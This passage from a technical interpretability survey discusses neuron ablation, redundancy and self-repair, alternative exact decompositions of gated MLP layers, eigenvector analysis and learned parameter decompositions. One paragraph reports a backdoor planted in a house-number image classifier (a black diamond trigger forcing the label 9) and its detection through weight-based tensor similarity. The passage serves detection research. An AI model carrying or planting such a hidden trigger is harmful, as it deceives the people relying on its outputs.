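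Zero was also an unusual value for these neurons. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their mean on other questions by only 0.12, so setting them to zero moved them about 20 times as far as normal variation would. Inputs unlike any in training can disrupt later layers, even if the neurons carry no information specific to the task.

Both problems appear as a large effect from zero ablation and a small one from substituting mean or resampled values. General damage should also make the model worse at unrelated tasks, and ablating random sets of equally active neurons should do similar harm. A group's role may also be generic if ablating it has the same effect on every question, as it did here.

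### More than one set can do the job

Yavuz's second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, he patched 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. He counted an answer as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate name, "Simba", to the correct one.

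| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped an answer | Flipped answers with two non-overlapping subsets that each worked | Margin lost on the same question | Margin lost on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 | 152% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 | 189% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 | 182% | 11% |

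Random neurons never flipped an answer, though Yavuz drew only one random group per question. The last two columns give medians. A loss above 100% means the intermediate name overtook the correct answer.

The groups were far more specific than the one in the capital-city experiment. They had similar effects on rephrased versions of their own question but little effect on other questions. However, the full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, at least two separate parts of the group could each produce the flip on their own, so it would be wrong to call any one part "the" neurons responsible.

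Separate working subsets were common when the model had been unsure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original margin was below 4 logits, and in 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the general pattern is plausible because many small changes can reverse a narrow preference. Reports of how many neurons it takes to flip an answer should therefore include the original margin.

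Content-matched controls weakened the interpretation here too. Giving the neurons values from an unrelated two-step question removed a median of 85% to 92% of the margin, depending on the model, with wide uncertainty. So part of the effect came from disrupting the normal answer rather than from supplying the name "Simba".

These findings apply only to subsets of the 12 selected neurons. Yavuz selected them largely by their individual effects, so he could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Working sets may also exist entirely outside the 12.

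### Removing layers one at a time and together

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that redundancy makes strict tests of necessity hard to pass. If two neurons can each produce the behaviour, removing only one has no effect, and a researcher who tests neurons one at a time may dismiss both.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, compared single and joint removal in five models that sometimes wrote the wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation. They found the late MLP layers that contributed most to the sign, then removed the part of each layer's output along a "sign direction". This is coarser than removing single neurons because it removes the sum of all the layer's product terms along that direction. The table shows the change in the wrong sign's logit lead over the right one on new determinant problems.

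| Model | Strongest single layer | All selected layers | 40 random five-layer sets: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 (−1.42 to +0.16) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 (−1.47 to +0.17) |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 (−0.36 to +1.31) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 (−0.57 to +0.16) |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 (−4.47 to −1.27) |

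The difference was largest for Llama on 21 integration problems. Removing the strongest layer lowered the wrong sign's lead by 3.46, and removing all five lowered it by 7.09. The 40 random sets lowered it by 0.29 on average and by 0.96 at most.

A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects is the sign that several layers write the same thing and compensate for one another. Agarwal and colleagues infer this redundancy from small single effects and a large joint effect, but small effects that simply add up would produce the same pattern. In Qwen, the second-strongest layer had an effect of −0.42, so the single effects of five layers could add up to a fall of at most 2.14. The joint fall was 2.52, which suggests redundancy. The results for Llama and Gemma are consistent with effects that simply add up.

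Phi is harder to explain. Its selected layers had almost no joint effect and did less than every random set. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that about 15 late layers write the sign redundantly. But removing the sign direction from the whole late window, layers 24 to 39, lowered the lead by only 1.28, compared with a typical lead of 17.8. Redundancy among those layers can't be the full explanation, because the test removed the direction from all of them. Some other part of the model must carry the sign or restore it.

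Direct effects would have been misleading. One attention head in Phi had a direct effect of +2.89 logits, larger than that of any MLP layer. Removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and this effect disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test. Some late heads in Gemma had almost no direct effect but changed the lead by about half a logit when removed.

In a further test, subtracting the sign direction at up to three times the basic strength corrected 13 of 14 new integration errors in which Llama had wrongly written a minus sign. The same intervention changed only about 4% of such errors in Phi.

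They also tried the intervention on correct answers. On determinants, it made 95% of Llama's correct minus signs wrong, but none of its 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents "minus", whether or not a minus is correct. Without this control, readers could have taken the corrected errors as evidence of a mechanism that produces mistakes.

The same comparison of joint and separate effects works for product terms, using growing sets of neurons. It also helps to rank the remaining neurons again after removing the first set, because a backup neuron may have little effect until then.

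### Later layers that appear to compensate

Removing a component can also change what later layers write in a way that partly restores the behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair. For example, earlier work on IOI found "backup" heads whose contribution rose after the main heads were removed. The usual interpretation was that the backups compensated for the missing heads.

Apparent repair after removing a neuron may simply be the loss of a later neuron's opposing effect. Suppose an early neuron adds 5 to a logit difference, and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 2, for a net effect of 3. Removing the early neuron lowers the total by 3 instead of 5. The later neuron's contribution rises from −2 to 0 because the input it was responding to is gone, although the rise looks like a repair of 2.

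Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains most of the compensation they see. A single ablation can't distinguish a neuron that switches on from one that was already pushing the other way, so they changed the early neuron's value in steps. Their models had to judge statements true or false, and each statement had a partner of the opposite kind. They placed every possible value v of the early neuron on one scale, which they call the dose:

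λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner.

Suppose the neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5, which is further towards "false" than the neuron's value on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +1.5, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation usually gives a dose near 0, though not for every pair, and the dose from resampling depends on which value is drawn. Different ablations of the same neuron can therefore produce very different amounts of apparent repair.

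Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict at each dose. They found that the contribution followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r measures how strongly the later unit r responds to the early signal, and own_r is that unit's contribution when the signal is at its midpoint. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight that opposes the early neuron in the normal model, and opposes it less as the early signal shrinks.

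The tests used Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation in results at ½ and −½. Seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

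Compensation could also occur because removing a component shrinks the residual stream, so the final norm scales up everything else. Ahmad and colleagues found that this rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

The straight lines are good evidence against units that suddenly switch on, but part of the straightness comes from the experiment's design. Each measurement compares a statement with its partner, and the early neuron's values move in opposite directions on the two. When the early signal enters both the gate and up readings of a bilinear neuron, the squared terms are the same for both statements and cancel. A sudden switch would generally not cancel, though the five doses tested could miss one that falls between them.

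The evidence also covers only one task at one token position. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their write vectors favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the count of 52 counterweights out of 81 can't be used to estimate how common counterweights are. Thirteen of the units did not clearly follow the law. Some models may have backups that do switch on, especially on other tasks.

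When later terms compensate for a neuron removed in an ordinary ablation, they change in the direction that offsets the lost contribution. To identify the kind of compensation, a researcher can set the removed neuron to several values between those it takes on two matched prompts and plot each later neuron's contribution. A contribution that already changes around the removed neuron's normal value indicates that the later neuron counteracts it even without ablation, while one that stays flat and then rises sharply indicates a backup.

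## Whether individual neurons are the right pieces

An ablation test can show that some neurons matter more than others, but not that neurons were the right units to test. The same readout of the same layer also splits exactly into other sets of terms, which can differ from the neurons' terms in number, size and sign.

### Several exact sums for one function

Along its readout direction, the toy layer's three neurons compute 3x₁x₂, x₁² − x₂² and −2x₁x₂ − 2x₂². These add up to

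x₁² + x₁x₂ − 3x₂²

This polynomial factors into a single product, (x₁ − 1.303x₂)(x₁ + 2.303x₂). Completing the square gives (x₁ + ½x₂)² − 3.25x₂². Eigenvectors give another pair of squares, 1.06(0.993x₁ + 0.122x₂)² − 3.06(0.993x₂ − 0.122x₁)².

| Decomposition | Terms at (2, 1) | Terms at (2, −1) | Size of the net at (2, 1), divided by the sum of the terms' sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons | 6, 3, −6 | −6, 3, 2 | 20% |
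| One product | 3 | −1 | 100% |
| Completed square | 6.25, −3.25 | 2.25, −3.25 | 32% |
| Eigenvectors | 4.71, −1.71 | 3.68, −4.68 | 47% |

Every row adds up to 3 at the first input and −1 at the second, and the rows have equal totals at all other inputs too. But they differ in which terms lower the readout at (2, 1). Neuron 3 lowers it by 6, one of the eigenvector terms lowers it by 1.71, and the single product has no term that lowers it.

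The freedom exists because the sum leaves out some information about the neurons. Multiplying each neuron's table of products w_ij v_ik by its readout weight and adding the tables gives 2 for "x₁ on the gate, x₂ on the up reading" and −1 for the reverse. Both entries multiply x₁x₂, so the function depends only on their total, 1. Entries of ½ and ½, or 100 and −99, would give the same output, which is why Pearce and colleagues keep only the symmetric part of the table. The sum also doesn't show how much each neuron contributed to a coefficient. Neuron 1 adds 3 to the coefficient of x₁x₂ and neuron 3 subtracts 2, but any contributions that total 1 would give the same coefficient.

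Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, work out the smallest number of terms that can reproduce a quadratic readout. A product of two readings is a difference of two squares:

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

One product can therefore supply one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The minimum number of products is the number of positive eigenvalues or the number of negative ones, whichever is larger, while a sum of squares needs one square for every nonzero eigenvalue. The toy readout has one eigenvalue of each sign, so it needs one product or two squares. When Arefin and colleagues fitted small bilinear layers to quadratics in eight variables, the error fell to machine precision at the predicted width, but almost all of it remained with one neuron fewer.

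A layer usually has far more neurons than this minimum. The small language model of Pearce and colleagues has a 512-dimensional stream, so each readout of a layer has at most 512 nonzero eigenvalues. That means 512 products are enough to reproduce any single readout, and 256 are enough if the signs are evenly split, while the layer has 2,048 neurons. The shortest list of products also isn't unique, because even two positive and two negative eigenvalues can be paired in more than one way.

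### The whole output leaves less freedom

The single product matches the toy layer along only one readout direction. Along another direction, the three neurons have different readout weights, which gives a different quadratic with different factors. A decomposition of the whole output has to work for every readout direction with the same gate and up weights.

The layer's third-order tensor covers all the readouts together, and each neuron contributes a rank-one piece built from its gate, up and write vectors. A third-order tensor often splits into rank-one pieces in only one way, apart from reordering the pieces and rescaling the vectors within each, whereas a matrix of rank two or more always splits in many ways.

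The best-known test for uniqueness is Kruskal's condition. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, state it for R pieces as

R ≤ (k_W + k_V + k_D − 2)/2

Here k_W is the largest number k such that any k of the neurons' gate vectors are linearly independent, and k_V and k_D are defined the same way for the up and write vectors. None of the three can exceed the stream's dimension d, so the condition allows at most about 1.5 neurons per dimension. MLP layers are usually wider than that, but the condition is sufficient and not necessary, so a wider layer may still have a unique decomposition.

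Domanov and De Lathauwer also collect and extend results on generic uniqueness, which hold for almost all weights but may fail for special ones. With d = 512, their formulas give these limits:

| Condition | Largest number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Kruskal's condition | 767 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer's new bound | 1,000 |
| An earlier bound based on powers of two | 65,536 |
| An earlier bound for complex numbers | 86,983 |

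The 2,048 neurons are well within the last two limits, so for almost all weights no other set of 2,048 rank-one pieces would give the same tensor.

This result may not carry over to a real bilinear layer, for two reasons. First, training doesn't draw weights at random, and it may produce the special cases. If two neurons have parallel write vectors, for example, their joint contribution is a single matrix, which can again be split in many ways. The second, more serious reason is that the theorems concern the raw tensor, which records which input slot is the gate, whereas the layer's function fixes only the symmetric part. Domanov and De Lathauwer's results for symmetric tensors require w_i = v_i for every neuron, which makes each neuron a square.

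Even so, counting the unknowns suggests that few alternatives exist. The symmetric tensor has about 67 million independent entries, and the three weight matrices have only 3.1 million numbers to match them. This count is a heuristic, and even a proof would rule out only alternatives with the same number of products. A longer list of products could still be exact, and so could a list made for one readout.

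### What a nonlinear gate settles

SwiGLU lacks two symmetries that a bilinear layer has. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, considers exchanging a neuron's gate and up weights, and multiplying one by a constant while dividing the other by it. Neither change affects a bilinear neuron's output. With a gate activation φ, the exchange preserves the output only if φ(g)/g always equals φ(u)/u, so φ(z)/z must be constant and φ must be linear. The rescaling also fails for SwiGLU and GEGLU, but it still works for ReGLU when the constant is positive, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant.

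With SwiGLU, toy neuron 2 contributes 2.86 at input (2, 1). Swapping its gate and up weights changes the contribution to 2.19. Doubling the original gate weights and halving the original up weights changes it to 2.99.

Arefin and colleagues explain the loss of freedom with a Taylor series. For inputs near zero, a SwiGLU neuron's value is

φ(g)u = ½gu + ¼g²u − (1/48)g⁴u + …

The first part of the series is an ordinary bilinear product. The next contains the gate value twice and the up value once, so the two are not interchangeable. Any replacement neurons must match every part of the series with the same weights, and φ fixes the ratios between the parts. The single product that replaced all three bilinear neurons no longer works. At (2, 1) it gives 2.00 or 2.96, depending on which factor is the gate, while the SwiGLU toy layer gives 3.76.

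Layers with SiLU or ReLU gates can keep some freedom, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z for both functions. Two neurons with the same up weights, opposite gate weights and opposite write vectors therefore sum to one bilinear product, whose gate and up weights can be exchanged as before. Arefin and colleagues use this identity to explain why small SwiGLU networks fitted x₁x₂ almost perfectly with two neurons. Freezing the sigmoid factors at one input restores the full freedom, because the readout is then quadratic.

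A SwiGLU layer's function therefore constrains its individual neurons more than a bilinear layer's does. But neither paper proves that a trained model's neurons are the only possible ones. Arefin and colleagues calculate minimum widths one degree at a time, and a full SwiGLU layer may need more neurons than any single degree requires. Breslow's note is purely theoretical.

### Eigenvectors for a chosen readout

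Pearce and colleagues proposed replacing the neurons of a bilinear layer with eigenvectors. The steps, with the toy layer as the example, are:

1. Choose an output direction q, such as a token's output vector.
2. Multiply each neuron's table w_i v_iᵀ by its readout weight q·d_i, and add up the tables. In the toy layer, the rows of the total are (1, 2) and (−1, −3).
3. Replace each pair of mirrored entries with their average. The rows become (1, ½) and (½, −3). Call this matrix Q.
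4. Compute the eigenvalues λ_k and unit eigenvectors e_k of Q. These are 1.06 with (0.993, 0.122), and −3.06 with (−0.122, 0.993).
5. For any input, compute the terms λ_k(e_k·x)², which add up exactly to q·y.
6. Sort the eigenvectors by the size of λ_k and test how many the readout needs.

The terms have no cross-interactions, so each one depends on a single reading of the input. Each also has a fixed sign: an eigenvector term with a positive eigenvalue can never lower the readout, whereas toy neuron 1 contributes 6 at one input and −6 at another. The drawback is that an eigenvector term does not depend on the sign of its reading, so an input pattern and its negative have the same effect.

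Keeping the eigenvalues largest in magnitude gives the best approximation of Q for that number of terms, but not necessarily of the output on real data. In the toy layer, the eigenvalue larger in magnitude is −3.06, but its term is the smaller of the two at the input (2, 1), because that input lies mostly along the other eigenvector.

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on image classifiers with an input embedding, one bilinear layer and an output layer. For handwritten digits, they used each digit's output vector as q. A small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom curve. On clothing images, the leading eigenvectors detected edges such as the gap between trouser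 legs.

Across five training runs of the classifiers at each size, the leading eigenvectors for a given digit had average cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so the method found nearly the same pattern each time. In another test, the network had to recognise images similar to one particular "1" or to its negative, a task with a known answer. One eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue and was enough to do the task.

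The most direct causal evidence comes from changing the images. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to build patterns that they added to images to make the network misclassify them as a chosen digit. These patterns lowered accuracy more than random rearrangements of the same pixels did. In a network trained without added noise, the eigenvectors showed that it relied on pixels near the image's edge that are almost never active. A pattern confined to those pixels was enough to make the network misclassify images.

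In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, the method explained how one layer handled phrases such as "not good". The readout was a sparse autoencoder feature that became active after negations and favoured positive words. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A negative-sentiment word alone activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancelled. Adding a negation activated the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue more strongly. The two terms alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's real activation.

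The two eigenvalues are nearly equal and opposite, so by the difference-of-squares identity, the two eigenvector terms combine into roughly one product of two readings. This product is easier to interpret as an AND gate for sentiment and negation. The eigenvectors were effective for finding this interaction, but a product may describe it better.

Pearce and colleagues picked that example by hand, but also ran a broader test on three language models with 6 to 16 layers. With two eigenvectors, the approximation had a correlation above 0.75 with most features. They counted only inputs on which the feature was active, and report generally lower correlations on other inputs. The result is therefore better evidence about what determines a feature's strength than about what activates it.

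The method's main limit is step 1. In a one-layer classifier, the output vectors provide natural readout directions, but in the middle of a deep model the researcher needs to know which directions matter. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which depend on training data, so the analysis no longer relied on the weights alone. When no directions are known, they suggest a singular value decomposition of the whole tensor, which finds output directions and their matrices together. They demonstrated this on a digit classifier.

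Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, but the concepts in a model need not be. Pearce and colleagues expect this constraint to make the eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. A SwiGLU model would also need to be converted first, as TinyLlama was.

### Comparing functions rather than neurons

If many sets of neurons can compute the same function, comparing two layers weight by weight may be misleading. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* offers a measure called tensor similarity that avoids this. It is the cosine similarity between two models' output functions, averaged over inputs from a standard normal distribution, and it can be computed from the weights alone. It equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

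All four decompositions of the toy readout have a similarity of 1 with one another. Neuron 2 alone gives the right output at (2, 1), but as a function it has a similarity of only 0.8 with the full readout.

In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on house numbers and then given a backdoor that made it classify any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Measures based on ordinary images missed the change because those images contain no diamond. Tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. In another experiment, a bilinear layer learned modular addition. The similarity between training checkpoints showed that the layer kept reorganising after its validation accuracy reached 100%.

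The measure requires a polynomial model, so it doesn't apply to SwiGLU layers. Normally distributed inputs may also differ greatly from a language model's activations, so two layers that differ only slightly by this measure could behave very differently on text. Tensor similarity is most useful for checking whether a proposed set of pieces reproduces a layer. It can't be used to choose between exact decompositions, because they all get the same score.

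Bilinear autoencoders apply quadratic pieces to the model's activations instead. A standard sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the table of products xxᵀ from learned quadratic functions of x. The simplest of these is a single square, (w·x)². A composite is a weighted sum of several squares, which can describe a curved region that would take many separate directions to cover.

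The composites reduced reconstruction error in language models. In Qwen 3.5, one composite responded to years, and another was positive on "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". Dooms and colleagues chose these examples by hand. They also trained autoencoders with different assumptions about the shape of the pieces. These recovered the same overall subspace of the activations but split it into different pieces, so a subspace may be a reliable finding even when its division into pieces is not.

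These autoencoders describe a layer's inputs but not how its weights turn them into an output. They can help identify inputs to trace through an MLP, but they don't replace its product terms.

### Learned pieces of the weights

The main argument against neurons is that a model may spread one computation over many of them and use each neuron in many computations. The list of neurons for one computation would then be long, and most of those neurons would also be doing something else. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find better pieces with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). This method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of learned rank-one matrices, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. Each learned matrix reads one direction and writes another, and can involve all of a layer's neurons.

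A second network estimates how important each piece is at every token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards decompositions in which few pieces matter at a time and the model's predictions stay about the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is fully or partly switched off. This includes combinations that an optimiser selects to change the predictions as much as possible.

This requirement excludes some empty explanations. Suppose a researcher invented a separate piece for each training text that reproduced the model's output on it. Keeping only that piece would give perfect results without revealing anything about the model. These pieces would fail VPD's test, because switching on the pieces for other texts would corrupt the output.

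Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which an average of 205 had any importance at a given token position. When they repeated the decomposition with up to eight times the smallest capacity, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which learn a sparse replacement for each MLP, used more pieces as their capacity grew, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. Some VPD pieces spanned several attention heads, so analysing one head at a time would split them.

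These advantages come with approximation error. The table shows the model's average loss on held-out text for each set of pieces kept. The last column is the fraction of the original training run after which the model had the same loss. All the decomposed versions leave out the remainder.

| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All learned pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
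| Each piece scaled by a random amount between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces do much more damage when they are chosen to be harmful. A 20-step search for such a combination produced a divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions. A 320-step search produced 40.2, so those pieces can still change the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness may be too strict a standard, because a search can exploit noise in circuits that the model isn't using. They still want more robustness than they achieved.

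Neurons avoid part of this problem because running all of them reproduces the original model by definition, without any training. But keeping only 205 neurons would also introduce error, so a fair comparison must limit both methods to short lists. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that short lists of neurons did about as well as lists of learned features on one grammatical task. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the argument that neurons are less wasteful than researchers had assumed.

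A drawback specific to learned pieces is that they depend on the procedure used to learn them. VPD balances five training objectives, and its importance scores come from a separate network and can be wrong. If an ablation has an unexpected effect, the cause could be the model or the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also found some evidence that certain pieces did two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of the input, so learning the pieces doesn't guarantee that each has one role.

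Their model had ungated GELU layers. Splitting both input matrices of a bilinear layer in this way would give an exact term for each pair of a gate-matrix piece and an up-matrix piece. In a SwiGLU layer, the gate pieces would combine inside φ, so their effects would not separate as cleanly.

### Choosing between decompositions

| | Neurons | Eigenvectors | VPD pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sum is exact | Any gated layer | A bilinear layer, along one readout | Any weight matrix, with the remainder included |
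| Number of pieces | The layer's width | At most the stream's dimension, for each readout | Depends on training |
| What the researcher must supply | An input | A readout direction | A training run and its settings |

The number of pieces in a list means little unless we know how much the list covers. A few eigenvectors may reproduce one readout and give no information about another, whereas one list of neurons covers every readout. The pieces also differ in size, because a VPD piece belongs to one weight matrix while a neuron's term uses weights from three.

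Cancellation helps to separate decompositions that are equally exact and equally short. The completed square and the eigenvectors both describe the toy readout with two squares, but the completed square has larger terms at (2, 1) and more of them cancels. Short approximations can make this much worse. Arefin and colleagues discuss x₁²x₂, which takes three cubes to write exactly, although two can come as close as desired:

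((x₁ + εx₂)³ − x₁³)/(3ε)

At x₁ = x₂ = 1 with ε = 0.01, the terms are 34.3 and −33.3, and they add up to 1.01 instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces the error but makes both terms larger. Ranking these terms by size would suggest two large opposing mechanisms, although the function has only one, much smaller product.

Some cancellation is real, though, because two neurons that cancel along one readout may still affect later layers separately. Low cancellation is a good reason to prefer one description of a readout, but not proof that the model computes the readout that way.

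To test stability, the researcher trains the same model again from a different starting point and looks for the same pieces. Neurons with the same index may not correspond across runs, so the researcher has to match them by their weights or by what activates them. The digit classifiers' leading eigenvectors pass this test well. The steady number of VPD pieces is weaker evidence, because the pieces themselves could still differ between runs.

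Interventions test whether the pieces help to predict or control the model. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one piece that was active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them all with "o". The edit worked but had some side effects. A standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples had fewer, both on nearby text and on text in general. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked. It shows that a learned piece can be used to change the model's behaviour, but not that it is better than a neuron.

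A direct comparison would test each method on the same model and behaviour, with the same number of adjustable weights, and measure both the intended change and any harm to the model's performance on other text. For an existing SwiGLU model, neurons are the best place to start, because their terms are exact and need no conversion or training. Learned pieces become worth the extra work when a behaviour depends on hundreds of neurons that also contribute to many other behaviours. In a bilinear model with a well-chosen readout, eigenvectors take very little compute, so they are worth trying alongside the neurons.
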